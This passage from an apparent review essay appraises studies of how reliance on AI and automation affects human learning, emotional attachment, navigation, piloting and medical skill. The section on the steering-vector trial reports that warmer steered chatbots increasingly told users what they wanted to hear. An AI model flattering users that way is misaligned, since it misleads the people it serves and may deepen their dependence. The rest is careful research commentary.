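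Four of Shen and Tamkin's programmers relied on AI more as they went along. They began with a question or two and ended by having the AI write everything, and they learned almost nothing from the second task. Although this resembles a cycle in which reliance weakens skill and so leads to more reliance, neither task required anything learned from the other, so a poor grasp of the first should not have made the second much harder. The programmers were also working against the clock, and may simply have noticed that the AI could do the whole job.

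Bastani and colleagues observed the same students over four sessions. Those with the unrestricted chatbot mostly asked for answers throughout. Students with the guided tutor sent more messages per problem as the sessions went on, and increasingly used them to try out their own answers or ask for help. Use therefore rose most in the group whose exam scores showed no loss, which is a reason not to treat rising use as a sign of harm. The classes without AI never got the laptops, so the experiment could not test whether students who had missed out on learning would have wanted the chatbot more than students who hadn't.

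The school experiment gives some evidence against the idea that students come to rely on AI because they lose confidence. In the Turkish classes, students who used the unrestricted chatbot didn't think they had learned less than the others, although they had, and students with the guided tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Students who don't notice that they have learned less won't turn to AI more out of worry, but they won't see a reason to cut back either.

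Liu and colleagues believe that the effect they found reinforces itself. They argue that each time people hand over a problem, working alone comes to feel slower and more tiring, so they are more tempted to hand over the next one. Their volunteers' greater readiness to skip problems is consistent with this, but it would also be expected if they were irritated that the assistant had disappeared and wanted to finish. Skipping a problem without penalty is also different from choosing to use AI.

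Some data from outside the laboratory suggest that students choose AI when they can and learn less as a result. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could easily do. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. The study covers far more students than any of the trials, but it is not an experiment, and students and their courses may have changed in other ways too. It also doesn't show that the students who had learned least then turned to AI more than others did.

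### Whether the ability comes back

The experiments provide even less evidence about recovery, because none of these teams had the AI users practise without it and then retested them. Liu and colleagues warn that effects building up over years could be difficult to reverse, but they have no data on reversal and say they don't know whether the effects last even a few hours.

The short exposures give some reason to hope that people can recover. If people did worse at fractions mainly because they had missed ten minutes of practice, another ten minutes would probably close most of the gap. The programmers could presumably learn Trio by doing the tasks themselves. Barcaui's students had not caught up after 45 days, but the test was a surprise, so they had little reason to study. Nobody knows how fast they would have caught up if they had tried.

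These results can't simply be multiplied up to a career. A programmer who learns 15 points less in half an hour doesn't learn 30 points less in an hour, and might learn the library properly the first time something breaks. But small gaps could add up if later lessons depend on earlier ones, as they do in mathematics. Bastani and colleagues tested each topic in the session that covered it, so their results don't show whether students who missed one topic struggled with the next.

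None of these experiments has shown deskilling in the strict sense of losing a skill one already had. Participants practised something or learned it for the first time with AI, for a few hours at most where the length is known, and were compared with people who had practised without it. A surgeon or pilot who already has a skill and uses automation for years could lose that skill in ways that a half-hour experiment could not detect.

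## Randomised trials of emotional conversation with AI

In the experiments on learning, researchers could take the AI away and give everyone a test. Emotional support has no equivalent test, because nobody can mark how well a person copes with a bad week, and because people without the AI would rely largely on other people.

Confiding in an AI would be self-entrenching if it displaced friendships, or the habits that sustain them, such as asking for help, listening in return and making up after a quarrel, and that loss made the person need the AI more. A trial therefore has to measure human relationships as well as demand for the AI, since someone can grow fond of a chatbot and still see their friends as often as before.

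### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out again. The two usually rise and fall together. A person who enjoys a podcast looks forward to the next episode, and loses interest if the podcast gets dull. But wanting can continue after liking has faded, as when someone keeps scrolling a feed that stopped amusing them an hour ago. In severe addiction, people go on seeking something even though it harms them.

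*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether friendly AI can separate wanting from liking, a distinction taken from addiction research, including work by Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge. Rising attachment and fading excitement are not always a bad sign, since both occur in many good marriages. So Kirk and colleagues also asked whether people felt better understood as the weeks went by, and whether their well-being improved.

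### Making an AI warmer or colder

Kirk and colleagues, who are based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, needed to change how friendly an AI was without changing much else about it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it processes in a series of layers. Using thousands of example conversations, the researchers calculated a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes the model's replies warmer and more personal when added at one of those layers. Subtracting the numbers makes the replies cold and formal, and adding half of each number makes them moderately warm.

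They applied the vector to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model at five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and personal interest in the user, and claimed to have had experiences.

Written instructions can also make an AI friendly, but users can easily persuade it to stop following them. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point friendliness scale, while a strongly steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. But the warmer the steered model became, the more it told users what they wanted to hear, so some of the effects attributed to warmth in this trial may be effects of agreement.

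The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census by age, gender and race. They talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten finished. The researchers randomly chose which version of the AI each person got, whether they discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session with the AI, and the researchers surveyed them again about a month later.

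### Fading appeal, growing attachment

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, which could be chance | Steady |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for every version, and faster for warm ones |
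| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for every version, and faster for warm ones |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end only |

Over 20 conversations, people's ratings of how engaging the warm versions of the AI were fell modestly, by about 3 points. The gap between the warm and cold versions narrowed, and about half of that change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging. People still found the warm versions more engaging at the end.

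Kirk and colleagues used the sadness rating as their main measure of wanting. It reflects separation distress, which users of companion apps have also described when a company changed or closed their app. The average rose by about 2 points a week, but most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI for good. It is therefore hard to tell whether attachment deepened over the month or people were reacting to the end of the study. The difference between the warm and cold versions is more reliable, because every group faced the same ending.

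To see whether people would act on their attachment, the researchers told them the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took unpaid time, yet 44% did it. People with moderately warm versions were the most likely to say goodbye, but those with the coldest version also did so fairly often, so the warm and cold groups did not differ overall.

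Most of these effects peaked at a strength of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was at about +0.3. Ordinary chatbots were therefore already close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

The topic mattered about as much as the AI's manner. Compared with people who discussed policy, those who discussed emotional topics ended up 7.5 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. They also scored higher on questions about acting on the AI's advice and wishing they could consult it between sessions. That gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

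These results are good evidence that warm AI and emotional topics make people more likely to say they want more conversation with AI. They are weaker evidence about behaviour, because participants followed a fixed schedule and could not choose to talk to the AI more. Separation distress and the wish for future companionship went together, as they would in a self-reinforcing cycle, but people who already liked the idea of AI companions could have scored high on both.

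### Wanting it more while liking it less

Averages can hide people moving in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends:

- 45% liked the AI more and wanted it more as time went on.
- 18% liked it less and wanted it less.
- 14% liked it more but wanted it less.
- 23% liked it less but wanted it more, which the paper treats as a sign of dependency forming.

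They then calculated how often warm AI added someone to the last group, using a measure from medicine called the number needed to harm, which is 1 divided by the difference in risk between two groups. For warm versions compared with cold ones it was 23, so for every 23 people given a warm AI, one more showed the pattern than would have with a cold AI. It was also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones, and 11 for warm AI and emotional topics together compared with cold AI and political topics.

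A number needed to harm of 11 means a difference of about 9 percentage points, and the reported odds suggest a rise from roughly 18% to 27%. So nearly a fifth of the people who discussed government policy with a cold AI also showed the "dependency" pattern. The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so a trivial drop in liking counted as much as a large one, and the jump in sadness in the final week would have pushed many people towards "wanting more". The 23% therefore does not measure the share of people who became dependent. The differences between groups are more informative because people were assigned to the groups at random.

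### No measurable loss of social connection

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Neither score differed between the warm and cold groups by more than chance would explain. Social health was slightly higher in the warm group, by an estimated 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. If warm AI weakened people's social lives more than cold AI over the month, the difference was probably tiny.

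People who had emotional conversations with AI ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Conversations with warm AI improved people's mood at the time, but the improvement faded over the month.

The trial supports the claim that demand for AI companionship grows, but not the claim that a capacity erodes. People wanted more AI companionship without any measurable loss of human companionship, so such a loss probably did not cause the extra demand. But ten minutes a day for a month may be too little to damage a friendship. The questionnaires also measured how connected people felt, and someone could be getting worse at difficult conversations for some time before losing any friends.

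Comparing a warm AI with a cold one also cannot reveal harm that both do. If any chatbot conversation replaced a phone call to a friend, every group would lose the same amount. The nearest thing to a group without AI was the single-session trial, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between trials. Two of the more striking results depend on that comparison. One is that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session. The other is that a month of political conversation was associated with better emotional health than a single session, while a month of emotional conversation made no difference. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations might have kept people from benefiting from something else. That is possible, but the people in the two trials may have differed in other ways. The margin of error printed for the political result, 0.08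 to 0.25, is also not centred on the estimate of 0.09, so one of those numbers is probably wrong.

### Whom people would rather talk to

An earlier trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology leads to a similar conclusion. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Neither assignment had a detectable effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use.

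The people who chose to use the chatbot most had worse results on these measures, whichever group they were in. This finding is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. A lonely person with free evenings has an obvious reason to spend longer with a chatbot, and loneliness and heavy use could also each increase the other. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one made people lonelier overall.

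In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) went back to the same 981 people and looked at whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, a human, both or neither. The earlier paper had not reported this.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 32% → 43% | 83% → 72% |
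| Open-ended | 25% → 34% | 81% → 75% |
| Non-personal | 20% → 19% | 83% → 82% |

Personal conversation seems to have made people more willing to confide in AI and less willing to confide in a human. This result calls for some caution because the groups already differed at the start by 11 points in their willingness to choose AI, which is more than random assignment would normally produce. The gap may have arisen because fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the analysis. The shift remained when Shi and colleagues allowed for starting preferences. But preferences are only what people say they would do, and in Fang and colleagues' analysis the personal group did not spend detectably less time with other people.

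Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments in which people discussed a recent emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or a human stranger. People first said which they would prefer. The survey then assigned partners at random, but moved anyone who waited more than three minutes for a human to the AI group. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that past choices shape later ones, and that this gradually leads people away from human connection.

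The experiments' own counts suggest that most of the change in preference was away from AI. Among people who talked to the AI, 68% had preferred AI beforehand, and the conversation raised that figure by only 2 points. The share preferring AI fell from 62% to 46% among those who talked to a human. One reason is that the human listeners were much less judgmental than people had expected. Since five minutes with a stranger had this effect, a preference for AI may be fairly easy to change, at least among people who have not held it for long.

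### Relief from loneliness

The case for companion chatbots rests partly on a week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). Participants rated their loneliness before and after talking to a chatbot each day. Their average rating fell from about 37 before a conversation to about 29 after it, which was more relief than they had expected.

Loneliness also fell gradually over the week, including in the control group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring. The relief from each conversation shrank as the days passed, much like the lift in mood in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Short-term relief is still useful, but it doesn't show whether the underlying problem is getting better or worse.

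In a trial reported in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those texting another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than keeping the journal did. Julia Freeland Fisher's *The human advantage we’re not leveraging* points out that both kinds of conversation generally felt good at the time. Students therefore could not easily have told from the daily experience which one was helping.

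Students who used the chatbot did not end up lonelier than those who kept a journal, so the trial is not evidence that the chatbot eroded anything. But it does suggest that a new student who spends evenings with Sam instead of a classmate would miss the improvement the classmate would have brought, and might also miss the chance to make a friend they could turn to in the second semester.

### Contact with other people

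The trial that comes closest to testing displacement directly took AI away from people who were already using it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States gave up AI for either two weeks or one day. The one-day group was the control, and its members gave up AI briefly so that both groups knew they were in a study about stopping. Stopping for longer reduced loneliness and increased social interaction.

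Only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of participants had never used AI for social purposes. Some of the extra contact may have come from participants asking colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. If so, practical use of AI can replace everyday conversations that people don't usually think of as emotional support.

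This is experimental evidence that AI use can displace time with people, which Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold versions could not provide. It is also encouraging, because it suggests that the displacement can be reversed. People who see more of others within two weeks of stopping must still have people to see and know how to approach them. They had been seeing less of others, but their ability to connect seems to have stayed largely intact. That may not be true of someone who has confided only in a companion app for three years.

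*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied people closer to that description. It surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being, though both links were weak. The study was not an experiment and measured in-person contact only at the second survey, so it cannot show whether the more involved users had lost contact with people or never had much.

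*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes a small five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people talked to a chatbot every day about social and emotional matters, while 60 used AI as they normally would. The daily users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and increasingly said they liked spending time with other people.

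### Carrying on by choice

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games such as Wordle for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Unusually, the trial also checked what people did once they were free to choose. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. With so few people, the trial could have missed a small effect.

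The Replika group reported a stronger desire to connect socially after one and two weeks, but the difference was gone by the third. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. The questions were about whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so the higher scores could equally mean that the chatbot had left them feeling more in need.

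Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had used the chatbot again, while 62% of the games group had gone back to their games. Only 6 of the 65 people in the Replika group were still using it. If three weeks of daily conversation created a strong need for more, most of these people did not act on it. This is a useful check on Kirk and colleagues' results, which were based on people's stated intentions.

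The comparison with crosswords may understate how habit-forming companion apps are. The researchers assigned Replika to people who might never have chosen it, and the people most likely to become attached are presumably those who seek out such an app. But even among Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI users, about a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped. People who had used the app mainly for companionship were about as likely to stop as anyone else. More intensive users were less likely to stop, but they were also less likely to answer the second survey, so the true share who stopped may be lower.

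### Help designed to end

AI can offer emotional support without an open-ended relationship. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested *overit*, a chatbot that holds a single conversation of about 20 minutes. It asks what happened, looks for a belief that is keeping the person unhappy, such as "I'm not good enough", and helps them question it and consider other explanations. It then asks what has changed in their thinking and ends with a definite goodbye. Because chatbots tend to agree with their users, a separate call to the underlying model checks whether the conversation has challenged the belief.

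The trial randomly assigned 254 adults to the chatbot or to a survey alone. On a standard questionnaire about breakup distress, the chatbot group improved by 9.2 points after a week and the control group by 3.7. After about a month, the chatbot group had improved by 9.8 points and the control group by 7.3. The chatbot group kept its gains while the control group partly caught up, as one might hope if the chatbot sped up an ordinary recovery. About a third of participants didn't answer the one-week survey. The control group had no conversation, so a sympathetic chat with no particular method might have worked as well as the chatbot.

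Stopping after one session prevents the chatbot from becoming a nightly habit, but people can still decide that AI is the best place to take their next problem, as many of Shi and colleagues' participants did after five minutes. Menzel and colleagues measured distress, moments of insight and opinions of the app, but not whether people later talked more to friends or to other chatbots. A trial could find out by comparing *overit* with an open-ended companion and recording whom each group turned to the next time something went wrong.

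## Long-term studies of navigators, pilots and doctors

The experiments on learning gave people AI for a few hours at most, which is too short for a driver, pilot or doctor to lose a skill built up over years. Other researchers have studied such people in their ordinary life and work, sometimes testing them again months or years later.

These studies can show whether skilled people get worse under real conditions, and roughly when. They are much weaker evidence of the cause, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to use the technology. Heavy users may have differed from light users from the start. If researchers compare the same people before and after a tool arrives, anything else that changed in between could explain the result.

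*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a review by Benge and Scullin (2025) that combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used technology. Such results are hard to interpret. Using technology may keep the mind active, but people whose memory is failing may also give up their computers, which would produce the same result even if technology did nothing for them.

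### Drivers who follow directions

People navigate in two main ways. Some learn where landmarks lie in relation to each other and build a mental map. Others learn a series of instructions, such as turning left at the petrol station. Instructions are easy to follow but useless when a road is closed, whereas someone with a mental map can work out a detour. Following a satellite navigator is more like learning instructions, so heavy users might get out of practice at making mental maps.

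In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) studied 50 young adults who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They estimated how many hours each person had used GPS over their lifetime, then had them explore virtual mazes without it. In one maze, 12 paths led out from the centre towards a landscape with mountains, trees and pyramids. People saw the paths in pairs and had to learn which path in each pair had an object at the end. They could form a mental map, learning for example that the object was slightly to the right of the pyramids, or they could simply learn to go left when they saw the pyramids. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that going left led to the wrong path but a mental map still worked.

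People who had used GPS more did slightly worse when the pairs first changed. In another maze, they noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. The correlations were between −0.20 and −0.26, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one, so lifetime GPS use accounted for only about 4% to 7% of the differences between people on these measures. GPS use had no detectable relationship with how quickly people learned the mazes.

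About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited everyone back, which they had not originally planned to do. Many participants had moved away, and only 13 returned. Among those 13, the scores of people who had used GPS more since the first visit tended to decline more or improve less. The correlation was −0.52 for map drawing and −0.68 for one of the trials with changed pairs.

These correlations are much larger, but also much less certain. The margin of error for the −0.68 runs from −0.91 to −0.10, or from an almost perfect relationship to a very weak one. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 22 correlations for the 13 people. Seven were statistically significant, all in the direction of harm, while chance alone would normally produce about one. However, many of the measures overlap, and in such a small group one unusual driver could affect several of them. The correlations also don't show how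 much skill anyone lost, only that heavier users did worse than lighter ones.

### Whether GPS use or poor navigation comes first

People who navigate badly have a good reason to use GPS, so the relationship could run the other way. Dahmani and Bohbot argue that it probably doesn't:

1. If people used GPS to make up for poor navigation, heavy users should think they have a poor sense of direction.
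2. Heavy users did not rate their sense of direction any lower than light users did.
3. Over the three years, people who used GPS more did not come to rate their sense of direction lower.
4. Therefore, GPS use probably weakened people's navigation, rather than the reverse.

The argument depends on people knowing how well they navigate, but the same study gives reason to doubt that they do. People who thought they had a good sense of direction made more mistakes after the researchers changed the pairs of paths. The third step is also very weak, because the margin of error for that correlation runs from −0.92 to 0.98, almost the full possible range. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small group.

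Later research casts doubt on the second step too. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), a review of 23 studies, found that people who used GPS more tended to rate their sense of direction lower (average correlation −0.25) and knew less about the layout of their surroundings (correlation −0.18). Miola and colleagues think the influence probably runs both ways, with poor navigators using GPS more and getting worse at navigating as a result.

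Poor navigators may be more likely to choose GPS, which complicates the evidence that GPS erodes skill. But that choice would also be half of a self-entrenching cycle, in which using GPS erodes skill and the loss of skill leads to more use. If Dahmani and Bohbot are right that feeling like a bad navigator does not lead people to use GPS more, then GPS erodes skill but the loss does not increase use, at least not through people's confidence. If Miola and colleagues are right, it does. None of these studies can separate the two halves of the cycle, because that would require testing people repeatedly to see whether a drop in skill comes before a rise in use.

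The 13 people who returned to Dahmani and Bohbot's laboratory after three years reported using GPS in more situations than before, although they did not feel more dependent on it. This increase alone is poor evidence of a cycle, since navigation apps were also spreading and improving.

Two large studies found no relationship between GPS use and tested ability. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation performance* (Yavuz et al., 2024) tested 822 people in the United States with a mobile game that predicts how well people find their way in real places. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs et al., 2025) gave memory and orientation tests to 895 British drivers with an average age of 71. The drivers who used GPS most had less confidence in their sense of direction but did no worse on the tests.

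GPS use may therefore be more closely related to confidence than to ability. The 2024 study *How is GPS used?* describes earlier findings that people who depend on GPS tend to be more anxious about getting lost, to believe that navigation ability is fixed, and to explore less. Such a person might use GPS for every journey and never find out that they could manage without it.

The older drivers who used GPS drove about 6,900 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for those who did not. Among people who were poor at finding their way, GPS users also drove more than non-users. These are only correlations, and people who drive more have more use for GPS. But if GPS keeps some older people driving who would otherwise stay at home, it may protect their independence even if it weakens their mental maps.

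### Testing the same people after three months

Only two of the studies that Miola and colleagues reviewed tested people again after months or years. One is Dahmani and Bohbot's, and the other is an experiment reported in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses* (Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues, 2018). For three months, 17 people wore glasses that displayed GPS directions, while 16 others found their way on foot without GPS. The researchers chose wearers partly by how willing they were to use the device and put people who already wore spectacles in the control group, so assignment was not random.

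Afterwards, both groups explored a virtual city and had to find places without a map. The people who had worn the GPS glasses did not do detectably worse. Brain scans suggested slightly weaker connections between the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, and some other regions. But only 16 of the 123 connections tested showed a change, and chance alone would produce about six, so the researchers called this result exploratory.

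The study was small and the exposure was light, about what a courier might get from following directions for a week. The wearers used the GPS for an average of 33 hours in total, and they were walking or cycling with the glasses on for only about 15 of those hours.

In most of the wayfinding experiments that Miola and colleagues reviewed, people had GPS during the test. These experiments cannot show erosion of people's own navigation skills, because they measure the person and the device together. On average, their results showed no clear benefit or harm.

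### Practising navigation again

Navigation can improve with practice. In *A Novel Training Program to Improve Human Spatial Orientation* (2020), McLaren-Gradinaru, Burles and colleagues had 15 volunteers learn their way around a virtual town in ten 45-minute sessions over 12 days. The volunteers started in a small area and travelled back and forth between landmarks until they knew how the places related to each other. Their accuracy on a different test of mental maps rose from 48% to 62%. None of the volunteers had lost their navigation skills through GPS use.

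An untrained group that took the same test twice improved from 55% to 62%, so about half of the trained group's gain may have come from repeating the test. The untrained group was also much younger and had a higher starting score. *Virtual Reality-Based Orienteering Training Improves Spatial Memory in College Students*, a 2026 study, reports a benefit for students who had difficulty finding their way, which suggests that even weak navigators can improve. Former heavy GPS users might improve faster than either group because they would be relearning, or more slowly if they are used to ignoring their surroundings.

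Slow relearning is mostly a nuisance for a driver in Montreal, but it matters more in the Canadian Arctic, where Inuit travellers have traditionally navigated by the wind, the shape of snowdrifts and the stars. Dahmani and Bohbot point out that the direct route shown by GPS is rarely the best one there because it does not account for danger. They add that a traveller who relies on GPS too heavily could die if the device fails. Traditional navigation is also hard to practise in an emergency.

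### Flying by hand and thinking ahead

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than most professionals have worked with AI. On a typical flight, the autopilot steers the aircraft while a computer follows the planned route. Pilots must still be able to take over, often when flying is most difficult, because automation tends to leave people the hardest part of the job.

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator to find out which skills they had retained. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand was largely intact, though they seldom used it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more when automation was doing the work.

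It is plausible that pilots retain manual skills better than cognitive ones, since people can usually still ride a bicycle after years without one, but few can still solve the equations they learned at school. The difference matters for safety because a pilot who can hold the aircraft steady also needs to know where to fly it. However, a simulator test doesn't show how pilots performed before they flew automated aircraft, and some may always have been better with the controls than at diagnosing faults. The test can therefore suggest which skills need more attention, but not how much of each the pilots lost.

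To keep pilots' skills from fading, airlines bring them back to the simulator at regular intervals to practise emergencies, and regulators encourage airlines to let them fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are quiet. This is a real-life version of the practice quotas in the mathematical models, except that pilots have to demonstrate the skill as well as practise it.

Casner and colleagues' results suggest that some of this practice may target the wrong skill. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but still follows a map display and steering cues is practising hand-flying, which holds up fairly well anyway. To practise the other skills, the pilot would have to work out the aircraft's position without the map, or deal with an instrument that gives false readings. Both are safer in a simulator than with passengers on board.

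### Colonoscopies without AI

The best-known evidence that AI can deskill experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for disease, particularly adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of how well doctors find adenomas is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

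Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that experienced doctors at several centres did without AI, before and after AI became a routine part of their work. This makes the study a kind of withdrawal test. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If lost skill caused the fall, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about six of every 100 patients.

A commentary in the same journal called this the first clinical evidence from real-world practice consistent with deskilling by AI. Ahmad (2025) and other critics soon raised several objections, which Margondai and colleagues summarise:

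- The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find.
- The study did not report withdrawal times, meaning how long doctors spent looking as they drew the camera back out.
- The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.
- Only 19 doctors took part.

A change in patients could look like a loss of skill. Suppose, for example, that doctors always find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk ones. If 42% of patients are high-risk before AI arrives and 12% afterwards, the overall detection rate will fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, although the doctors are as good as ever. That would be a very big change, so it probably can't explain the whole fall unless the groups differed dramatically, but a smaller change could still explain part of it.

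Without the withdrawal times, it is hard to know what kind of loss occurred, if any. A doctor who looks for less time will miss more, even with perfect eyesight and judgement. The doctors may have hurried because the clinics had become busier, or because working with AI had got them used to moving faster. In the second case, the AI would be to blame, but the doctors would have picked up a bad habit rather than lost a skill. A hospital could deal with hurried examinations by setting a minimum time, but a doctor who no longer recognises a flat, pale growth needs retraining.

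The other measures did not fall significantly, which is some evidence against the deskilling explanation, because doctors who had become worse at seeing adenomas should also have found fewer per examination. This evidence is not decisive, because "not significant" means only that the study could not rule out chance, and advanced growths are uncommon enough that a real change would be hard to detect with so few doctors.

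A randomised trial by Ladabaum and colleagues (2023), however, found that the same type of AI did not improve detection. It seems odd that doctors would become dependent on a tool that was not helping. One possible explanation is that doctors look less carefully when they have AI assistance, which cancels out its benefit and leaves them detecting less once it is removed. That would fit both results, but neither study tested it.

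The fall in detection is a serious warning, and the critics have not shown that AI played no part in it. But it comes from a single before-and-after comparison and has several possible explanations. In 2026, Margondai and colleagues still described the field evidence on deskilling by AI as one disputed observational study, the precedent of aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

### A year of planning cancer treatment with AI

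A study of radiotherapy staff gives a closer look at how experts change as they get used to AI. Before a cancer patient receives radiation, specialists called dosimetrists design a plan that aims enough of it at the tumour while sparing healthy organs. Physicists and doctors then check and adjust the plan. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, followed 42 staff (15 doctors, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators) in a North American hospital system during its first year using an AI that drafts these plans.

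The hospital recorded 15% faster planning and slightly better plans, but none of its figures measured anyone's ability to plan without the AI. The evidence of deskilling therefore comes from what staff said and did in 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they thought aloud as they worked.

The most concrete early sign came from watching a dosimetrist who used to make three or four plans by hand and compare them. After seeing the AI's plan, she often stopped at one or two. No one noticed any mistakes in her work, and she said the AI's plans were fast and decent enough to be tempting. Stopping sooner may have been sensible, but it gave her less practice.

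A senior doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complicated plan, but now did so less often. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. The researchers then asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI during a workshop. They finished it, but took longer than they once had and found it uncomfortable.

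Ehsan and colleagues describe this exercise as informal, and they give no times for either the new plans or the old ones, so it can't support a precise conclusion. The researchers also changed the workplace they were observing. When staff began to worry, the researchers added a feature that showed which colleagues had altered the AI's plans and why, which staff said made them less inclined to accept the AI's suggestions blindly. Repeated discussions of fading skills may also have led people to see ordinary lapses as signs of decline. A smaller problem is that the paper quotes physicists numbered 13 and 14, but its list of participants has only 12.

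Even so, the interviews show a reliance on AI that test scores would miss, because it comes partly from workload. One dosimetrist said that without the AI she would "struggle to keep up with the caseload". Suppose a dosimetrist makes 100 plans a month by hand, and AI cuts the time for each by 15%. She can now make about 118, so the hospital may take on more patients. If it does and the AI then fails, she will be 18 plans short every month even if she has lost no skill. Any loss of skill would increase the shortfall.

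Experience seemed to offer some protection. Senior staff were more suspicious of the AI in unusual cases, and one doctor ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Some newer staff trusted it even in complex cases. They may never have learned to plan well by hand, a problem called never-skilling.

A few people found their own ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, and a physicist ran a weekly bet in which the colleague who came closest to guessing the AI's output won a free coffee. Another reviewed a case with the AI off after three instant approvals in a row. When a physicist proposed official time for manual practice, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Airlines are also under pressure to save time, but whether their pilots practice doesn't depend on persuading each manager.

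### How fast skills fade, who notices, and whether they return

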